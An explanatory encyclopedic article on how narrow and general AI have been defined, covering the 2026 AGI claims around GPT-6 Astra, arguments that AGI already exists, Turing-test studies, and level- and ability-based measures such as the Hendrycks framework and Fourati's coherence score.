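# Near-term AI capabilities and the distinction between narrow and general AI

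## What narrow and general AI have meant

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. A general system, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is competent across a wide range of tasks. Hardly anyone disputes this rough distinction, but people disagree about how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform across it. Those questions became more pressing in September 2026, when the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both said that AGI exists.

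OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him, via The Verge, as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." OpenAI did not make the claim formally in its launch materials (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). Before the launch, Brockman had called AGI "this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). Only days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,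 had reportedly dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

Jensen Huang of Nvidia followed within the week by declaring that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, so Huang has an obvious interest in the claim. It was his second such declaration of the year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

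The AGI Society, a research association that runs a conference and a journal, examined both claims a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Society therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and the coffee test, in which it must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The Society holds that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and it notes that nobody has evaluated Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions.

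The distinction also depends on what counts as one system, since a company's models may together do a great many things without any one of them being general. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalize and verify it.

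### Where the terms come from

The oldest pair of terms in this area, strong and weak AI, concerns whether computers can understand, not how many tasks they can do. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle defined strong AI as the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things, and weak AI as the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. A program that truly understood chess and nothing else would confirm strong AI in Searle's sense despite being very narrow, but a machine that did every human job without understanding anything would not.

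Later writers blurred this distinction. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson used "strong AI" as another name for human-level AI, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) notes. The mix-up persists with the newer term "AGI". In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now talk about AGI mean either superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) or something like consciousness.

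"Artificial general intelligence" seems to have first appeared in 1997, in a paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could take a person's place in almost any industrial or military operation. Few people noticed the term, but around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same phrase to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title, and it spread from their circle. "Narrow AI" came into use as the contrasting term in the same years.

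After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, some researchers felt that their colleagues had settled for mastering single games. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, recalls in the same article that the term was a pejorative that made everyone outside the AGI camp look frivolous, though many of the "narrow" projects later helped the field advance. Brockman's account in the Stratechery interview supports her view. He traces Astra's skill at operating a computer to a 2015 idea for an AI trained end to end on screen pixels, keyboard and mouse, and OpenAI's early work on that idea involved video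 games.

People have since come to expect more of a general machine in one respect and less in another. They now expect less physical ability. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. Robots turned out to be bad at physical tasks like this. That is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse. Mitchell says that definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks, narrowing first to cognitive tasks and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

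In other respects the standard has risen. After each success, at chess, at Go and in conversation, people in the field revised their idea of real intelligence to exclude the new achievement, a pattern known as the "AI effect". Some of these revisions were reasonable, though they can look like bad faith. Many people had supposed that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat a chess champion. Deep Blue did it by searching some 200 million positions a second and could do nothing else, so it made sense to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. Such a revision is harder to defend when nobody can say what was wrong with the way the machine passed. As Musser observes, the leading laboratories in 2026 are instead trying to erase the distinction between AI and real intelligence that the field used to defend.

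### Breadth, depth, learning and autonomy

Part of the confusion comes from the word "general", which is used for four properties that a system can have separately. Two of them are breadth, meaning how many kinds of task a system can do, and depth, meaning how well it does each. Musser gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. A chess engine, like the calculator, has depth without breadth. Someone who denies that a model is general because its essays are mediocre is criticizing its depth.

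A language model also starts from a single task, so it is less obvious why it should be broad. The model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers feed it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually follows had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average penalty over an enormous body of text.

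Language models are trained to predict text, without arithmetic or translation being set as a goal. But the text contains many sums, sentences followed by their French translations, and detective stories that name the murderer on the last page. A model can memorize the continuation of "17 × 24 =" but not the answer to every such problem, so past a certain point the easiest way to reduce its prediction error is to learn some working method for multiplication. Chess positions don't contain this variety of tasks, so a chess engine learns only chess. For this reason, Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a broader capacity. Musser notes that this is false of people, because patients who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation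 between language and reasoning. Researchers still have to determine, case by case, how much of a model's skill comes from learned methods and how much from stored patterns.

A model trained only to predict text continues whatever it is given, so it might respond to a question by writing more questions. Developers therefore add a further stage, reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored (for example, by a human rater or a program that checks whether the code runs), and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to advances in both stages, along with work on alignment. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply when answers are simple to check, which probably helps to explain why models are so strong in mathematics and programming. It improves abilities unevenly, and researchers call the result jagged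 because models are far above human level on some tasks but below it on others that people find easy.

The ability to learn is a separate property. A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. It can pick up a pattern from examples in its instructions and apply it, but the next user gets the same model as before. In continual learning, a system would keep and build on what it learned in use. The usual substitute is to let the model write notes and read them back later. Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether notes were the long-term answer, or whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously. Brockman thought it a detail whether memory sits in the weights or in a "scratchpad", provided that the system adapts to what its user needs, and he said that notes had gone further than anyone had reason to expect. A sceptic can answer that notes hold facts and instructions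 more readily than skills. How much a system must read to learn also matters. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less.

Systems also differ in autonomy, the capacity to pursue a goal without a person directing each step. Early chatbots had almost none despite their breadth, and even a thermostat, which has almost no breadth, has a little. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it completes the task or stops trying. Fried reports that in OpenAI's demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also looking for food and booking a tennis court. This kind of autonomy also increases breadth. Brockman says earlier models could use only programs for which somebody had written a connector, whereas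 a model that operates the screen, mouse and keyboard can in principle use any software a person can.

An agent also needs a harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The harness can matter as much as the model. Business Standard reports that on one puzzle test, the same Astra model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that let it keep its reasoning between moves. Whether the higher score describes the model or the model plus its software depends partly on what one means by "the system".

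Figures like these come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated once the best systems score near the maximum, since their scores then no longer distinguish them. Scores can also overstate or understate ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to the nonverbal cues of the people around it. It adds that a test-taker can look stupid merely because the procedure is unfamiliar. Mitchell makes a related complaint that a model's good score on the bar exam does not show that it can do what a person with the same score could do.

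The four properties sort the examples as follows.

| System | Breadth | Depth | Learning in use | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Far above any person | None | None |
| Chess engine | One game | Above every human champion | Usually none | Picks its own moves, within the game |
| Early language model | Almost anything in text | Mostly poor | From examples in the prompt, then lost | Almost none |
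| 2026 agent such as Astra | Much of what people do at a computer | Very high in places, uneven | Within a task, and through notes | Carries out tasks of many steps |

The early language model already counts as general if breadth is the only criterion, but someone who cares most about learning may not consider even the 2026 agent general.

### Two questions that sort the definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues, who want to replace AGI with a different goal, usefully sort the definitions they criticize by whether a system must be able to do tasks out of the box or be able to learn them. Suppose one machine could do every existing office job from the day of its release but could never learn a new one, and another started out knowing almost nothing but could learn any job in a month. Only the first machine would qualify under a definition based on doing tasks, at least until the month was up,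 while only the second would qualify under a definition based on learning.

Definitions of general AI differ in whether a system must perform tasks or be able to learn them, and in which tasks count. The tasks may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. OpenAI's charter uses the last category and requires performance, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also require performance, but across the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, including abilities not used in paid work. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the broadest scope in 2007, measuring the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle tests, focuses on learning, specifically how efficiently a system acquires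 new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues also focus on learning, and their preferred goal includes important tasks that no human can do.

The arrangement has no axis for subjective understanding, depth or autonomy. Goldfeder and colleagues mention a possible third axis, running from observable ability to the subjective understanding that concerned Searle, but set it aside because it offers no test that a system could fail. OpenAI's definition requires both depth and autonomy, since systems must "outperform" people and be "highly autonomous". A model that only matched human workers in every occupation, or surpassed them only with supervision at each step, would not meet that definition, however broad its abilities.

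## The view that general AI already exists

Some researchers think that language models were already general well before Astra. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made that claim about ChatGPT and its rivals in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in 2023. Four academics argued the same in the journal Nature in February 2026, by comparing the evidence for intelligence in machines with the evidence we accept in people. If they are right, AI crossed no decisive threshold in September 2026, and Brockman and Huang were late to recognize that it was general.

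### Tasks that nobody planned for

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, distinguish narrow from general systems by whether engineers chose the system's tasks in advance and trained it on each one. For example, MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatments. On this account, a model trained on fifty tasks is still narrow, because engineers had to think of all fifty and collect examples for each.

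Unlike with a narrow system, a user can describe to a language model a task that no engineer had in mind. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of asking for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. The prompt defines the word, and the model has to work from the definition. They give this ability special weight because it extends a model's range beyond its training text to whatever anyone can describe. They also count the variety of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input that models handle as evidence of generality. Large models can translate between two languages even when their training data contains no example translations for that pair, which is hard to explain as retrieving stored answers.

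They compare these models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. It was slow and unreliable, but people could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which made it general-purpose, unlike its predecessors. Later computers were faster and had more memory. They think the invented citations and bad arithmetic of 2023 were likewise flaws in a machine that was already general.

The analogy somewhat overstates the case for language models. Computer scientists can prove that a machine with loops, conditionals and enough memory can run any program that another computer can run, but no such theorem guarantees that a model that accepts any instruction will carry it out well. The claim therefore depends on how competent the models are, and the two writers restrict it to information tasks that people can do, pose and answer in ordinary language, and score. They also share Mitchell's doubts about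 exam scores, because developers often tune a model to the exact kind of question on the test. They would rather rate models on many dimensions than give a yes or no answer, though their title states that general AI already exists.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), arguing that the claim was one in a long line of premature announcements, going back to Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that a summer's work could solve computer vision.

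### The argument from how we judge people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, put less weight on untrained tasks and more on fairness. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, and Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist. In this Comment, which Nature invited, they argue about existing evidence and report no new experiment. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

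According to Johnson, who wrote their university's account of it, the article first rejects four requirements for general intelligence. The first is perfection, since even specialists have gaps in their own fields. The second is universality, since no person can do every cognitive task. An octopus, for example, can control its eight arms independently, which no person can. The third is resemblance to humans, since the human brain is only one possible design. The fourth is superintelligence, since the question is only whether a machine matches people. The standard throughout is an individual human, so a model does not have to equal the best number theorist and the best physicist at once.

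They then sort the evidence into three levels. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They argue that the leading models of early 2026 had reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would be unfair because very few people reach it.

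*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the step that links this evidence to the conclusion. We infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, rather than by looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues say that the same applies to machines. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the site, identifies this as an inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts the hypothesis that best accounts for what one observes. The steps of the argument are roughly as follows.

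1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, about as well as an individual human does them.
2. We are right to credit other people with general intelligence on the evidence of what they say and do, because their intelligence is the best explanation of it.
3. Current language models converse and solve problems at least as well, and over as wide a range, as people whom we credit on this evidence.
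4. We should judge machines by the same kind of evidence, and nothing else that we know about them supplies a better explanation of their behaviour.
5. Therefore current language models have general intelligence.

The clause about better explanations matters a good deal, since an inference of this kind fails as soon as a better explanation turns up.

### What the Turing test result can show

The best-known evidence for the lowest level comes from a version of the imitation game, which Turing proposed in 1950 to approach the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator converses in text with a person and a machine at the same time and has to say which is which.

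Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the Turing test under controlled conditions. (This is Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist at the same university, not the Leon Bergen of the Nature article.) The judges were undergraduates and paid online volunteers, nearly 500 participants according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Each judge chatted on a split screen for five minutes with another participant and one of four systems, then picked the human. The judges knew that exactly one of the two was a machine. In some conditions, the researchers gave the model a "persona" prompt telling it to adopt a particular human character and writing style.

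| System | Persona prompt | Judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so a perfect imitation of a person should be picked as the human half the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time and the real person only 27%. The model evidently matched their idea of how a person chats better than the real people did.

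The other results in the table make it hard to read these scores as measurements of intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same weights with and without the persona, so changing the prompt almost certainly did not double its general intelligence. ELIZA, which applies a few stored rules, did about as well as GPT-4o, which has far broader abilities. Benjamin Bergen told the university that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models won partly by making the mistakes a human would make. He and Jones had seen signs of this in an earlier study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), which gave each judge a single partner. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for actual humans, and their verdicts seemed to depend more on style and social manner than on intelligence as people traditionally understand it.

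The passing result looks solid. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that three systems reached at least 50% with suitable prompts, and it includes a replication with 15-minute conversations. A well-instructed model can pass for a stranger in a short chat with a non-expert. That is enough for "adequate conversation", but premise 3 needs much more than conversation, and it has to rest on the expert level.

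### Body, world, goals and learning

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. Four of them ask for something that human intelligence has and language models seem to lack.

One objection is that general intelligence requires a body. The authors reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They consider the requirement anthropocentric bias. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks this misses the reason for the requirement, which is that an intelligent system must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, as Hawking did all his life. Daniel Story adds that the authors themselves defined AGI by what humans can do, and he counts control of movement among human cognitive abilities. The authors could answer Story by defining "cognitive" to exclude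 movement, as many definitions now do. But they would then be choosing one human-centred list of abilities over another, which would greatly weaken their charge of bias.

Critics also say that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues say this requires only being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By this test, a system that can predict whether a candle would have stayed lit under a glass jar has some model of candles and air. Ali Hasan points out in the same discussion that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese answers by following a rulebook. The man could also answer questions about the candle, but Searle holds that he would not understand any of them.

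Looking inside the models may not settle the matter. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined models of varying complexity and point out that even very simple ones form internal representations that match facts about the world, though nobody takes this as a sign that the simple models have humanlike intelligence. This finding undercuts arguments from internal representations, but it doesn't directly affect Chen and colleagues' argument, which relies on answers to questions. *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, gives a more relevant example. A contributor there reports that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because the models learned from written opinions and judges often have decisive reasons that they don't write down. The models therefore fail to predict what people would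 do, which counts against them even by Chen and colleagues' own criterion.

In reply to the objection about agency, Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered accurately when someone consulted it and otherwise did nothing. They grant that models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start them, but they deny that intelligence requires autonomy. Conner thinks they assert this more than they argue for it. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, premise 1 leaves out a necessary condition. Their reply also means that their claim of AGI differs from any that OpenAI could make under its charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems". An oracle could meet their definition but not OpenAI's.

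The last of the four objections is that children learn from a few examples while models need enormous amounts of text. The paper answers that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took one year. This is convincing if intelligence means what a system can do now, but irrelevant if it means how efficiently a system learns.

### Where the critics break the argument

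Maudlin attacks premise 1 with an old thought experiment about a table that lists a good reply to every possible conversation up to some length. A machine that merely looked up its replies in the table would pass any test conducted through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. The table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000^100 = 10^400 strings of just 100 words, and the visible universe holds only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table is impracticable but says his point is conceptual.

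Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer criticisms of this kind by refusing to require that an intelligent system be built in a particular way. They say that if a test passes the wrong systems, it should be improved. This doesn't answer Maudlin's example, because one can always imagine a table large enough to pass the improved test. The example seems to refute premise 1 as a definition. It weakens the inference less, because no actual model is a table of that sort, and a machine that couldn't exist is a poor alternative explanation of what a real one does.

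His objection to premise 4 is more serious. He compares judging intelligence to judging fruit in a grocery shop. A glance is normally enough, but not if you know that skilled people have been making imitation fruit and may have stocked the shelf with it. We know that other people have human brains and grew up much as we did, and that engineers built language models by training them on what people wrote. He says that taking this difference into account is sound reasoning, not bias.

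Bayes' rule makes the point more exact. Write *I* for "the system is generally intelligent" and *B* for its behaviour. Then

P(*I* | *B*) / P(not *I* | *B*) = [P(*I*) / P(not *I*)] × [P(*B* | *I*) / P(*B* | not *I*)].

The left side gives the odds that a system is intelligent after we see its behaviour. These are the earlier odds multiplied by how many times likelier the behaviour is from an intelligent system than from an unintelligent one. Suppose someone starts with odds of one to ten. If a fluent chat is only twice as likely from an intelligent system as from a good imitator, the odds rise to one to five. If correct solutions to many new expert problems are a hundred times as likely, the odds rise to ten to one. Maudlin's argument therefore weakens the evidence from conversation, which imitation would produce anyway, much more than the evidence from hard problems that were not in the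 training text. How many of the models' expert results come from such problems is an empirical question. On Leiter Reports, one contributor argues that models only interpolate between examples they have seen. Another answers that in data with so many dimensions almost every new input lies outside the examples, so the distinction between interpolating and going beyond the examples explains very little.

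Critics can also object that Premise 1 assumes a disputed account of intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to do certain tasks, then evidence of that ability is evidence of intelligence, but someone who thinks intelligence consists in understanding need not accept this. Defenders of the premise can reply that it rests on clear cases, such as people and pocket calculators, and not on a definition. But those cases don't decide between the two accounts, since people have both understanding and broad ability and calculators have neither. The objection seems fair to that extent, but it leaves open whether the models have broad ability, which is all that many people who use the term "AGI" want to know.

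Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, deny premise 3. They say that developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on similar data, and that these models falter when conditions change even modestly. They also reject premise 4's inference from similar behaviour to similar capacities. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but this did not show that pigeons reason abstractly. In one comparison of how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources, the two often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

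Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but slow adoption could keep that figure low regardless of what the models can do. They also give little weight to the models' solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems stayed unsolved due to their obscurity. That objection wouldn't apply to OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, if it holds up, because that problem is well known.

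Two recent works argue on more theoretical grounds that benchmark results cannot establish premise 3. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks do not test all the structural requirements of general intelligence, so rising scores cannot show that a model meets them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, arguing that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems one would have to model to build it. It also cites recent benchmark audits as a reason to distrust the scores.

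Other critics doubt that the question is well formed. A contributor to Leiter Reports asks what "it" refers to when we ask whether it is intelligent, since companies decide where one model ends and the next begins. But a fixed set of weights is a fairly definite object, and one can specify the harness too. Kenny Easwaran, on Daily Nous, points out that the comparison with humans assumes they have general intelligence, which some researchers reject.

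The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to treating "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. It accepts that AI can do many of the clever things people do and is not confined to one kind of problem. But it argues that "AGI" suggests something grander, such as C-3PO or the android Data from Star Trek, and that people often use the term interchangeably with "superintelligence". Chen and colleagues explicitly distinguish AGI from superintelligence, yet a reader who hears that AGI has arrived may still take away the stronger claim. The post also says that people adopted "AGI" recently because marketing had stretched the word "AI", but the term is more than twenty years old. Finally, it argues that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities" and not a single thing that a system has or lacks. This challenges premise 1 and suggests comparing models with people ability by ability.

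## The view that general AI means matching the human range of abilities

Chen and colleagues judge a model against a person as a whole. Other researchers also take people as the standard, but break human intelligence into separate abilities and ask how many a machine can match. The best-known measurement of this kind, from October 2025, put OpenAI's GPT-5 a little over halfway to the human standard.

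### Levels and degrees

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and replaced the single threshold with a grid. The grid has two columns for breadth, narrow and general. Its rows show depth, with five levels of performance above a level 0 for things that are not AI.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
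|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

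The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. The language models of 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level but were still Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so their overall rating was Emerging. Morris and colleagues don't require a general system to perform physical tasks, but it must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help.

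Part of the disagreement about whether AGI exists is about which performance level in the grid should count as AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that it already exists fits Emerging AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI. Morris and colleagues think most other definitions correspond to Competent AGI. They agree with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that breadth is crucial, but reply that a model that writes code without being reliably correct doesn't yet perform well enough.

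Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to having only two columns, because generality comes in degrees. They propose five:

1. mastery of one task, such as a single game;
2. mastery of a family of closely related tasks;
3. success in several domains that call on different cognitive abilities;
4. success in the majority of human cognitive domains;
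5. success in all of them.

AlphaGo gets a 1 and Waymo's self-driving car a 2. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model that could use tools such as a web browser, both get a 3. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had already made a smaller fix by adding a "Broad" column between narrow and general for systems that reach expert level in some skills and also handle general tasks.

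The objection holds for the columns but is weaker against the definition behind them. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level, and a range can be any size. The five degrees are also rather coarse, since a chatbot and a tool-using agent get the same one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate the two on other scales, which cover autonomy, the complexity of a system's goals and its effect on its surroundings. Determining whether a system has reached the fourth degree also requires a list of cognitive domains and a rule for counting them.

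Morris and colleagues also did not settle which tasks count, whether the people in the comparison may use tools, or what share of the tasks a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people fail at some tasks too. Until these questions are settled, where Astra belongs on the grid is a matter of judgment.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and lists those abilities. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, who had called earlier announcements of AGI greatly exaggerated.

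Their list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built up by factor analysis. They give many people many different tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating a string of digits also tend to be good at repeating a list of words, the analysis attributes both scores to a shared factor. In its basic form, the score of person *j* on test *i* is

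*x*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ᵢ₁*f*₁ⱼ + *λ*ᵢ₂*f*₂ⱼ + … + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where each *f* is the person's level on one factor, each *λ* is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and *e* is whatever is peculiar to that person's result on that test. Over a century of such studies led to a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

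Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each a weight of 10%. They count a system that scores 100% as AGI. They adapted tests designed for people to the narrow abilities within each broad one, and they test narrow abilities separately because a system might complete a larger task by using one ability to make up for a weakness in another. They published sample items rather than a fixed benchmark, so anyone can assess a system by hand using those items and any better tests that become available.

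| Ability | A task of the kind they use | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem or an integral | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
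| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after it has turned | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
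| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Between the two models, mathematics, reasoning and hearing improved a great deal, while storage, retrieval and speed did not improve. Both models retrieved ideas fluently but got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. One test question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and to answer it well, a model must point out that he never fought there.

The 57% is the score of a model from 2025. The project's website gives scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but nobody appears to have published one for a 2026 model such as Astra. Even a current score would not be a prediction of job automation, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately measure cognitive abilities and exclude economically valuable specialized know-how.

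### What a weak ability does to the total

GPT-5's scores on the ten abilities, each out of 100, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57. With this kind of average, a point gained in one ability fully makes up for a point lost in another.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks that this flatters uneven systems. He argues that abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory, so a severe weakness holds back the whole system however strong the rest of it is. He therefore replaces the arithmetic mean with a family of power means. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

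*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. When *p* is 0.5, the formula averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. GPT-5's square roots average about 7.0, which gives 49. When *p* is 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because one of its scores is 0.

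Fourati also tried a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that is identical except for a score of 30 in long-term memory storage. This barely changes the arithmetic mean but greatly changes the stricter means.

| Way of combining the scores | GPT-5, with storage at 0 | The same profile, with storage at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 57 | 60 |
| Power mean with *p* = 0.5 | 49 | 57 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 54 |
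| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 49 |
| Lowest score alone | 0 | 30 |
| Average of *M*ₚ for *p* from −1 to 1 | about 22 | about 54 |

Each row reflects a different assumption about how far strength can offset weakness. With the arithmetic mean, it can do so completely. With the geometric mean, doubling one score offsets halving another, but no score can offset a zero. If only the lowest score counts, strength elsewhere has no effect. Fourati's coherence score is the average in the last row rather than the result for a single value of *p*, and he reports 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5.

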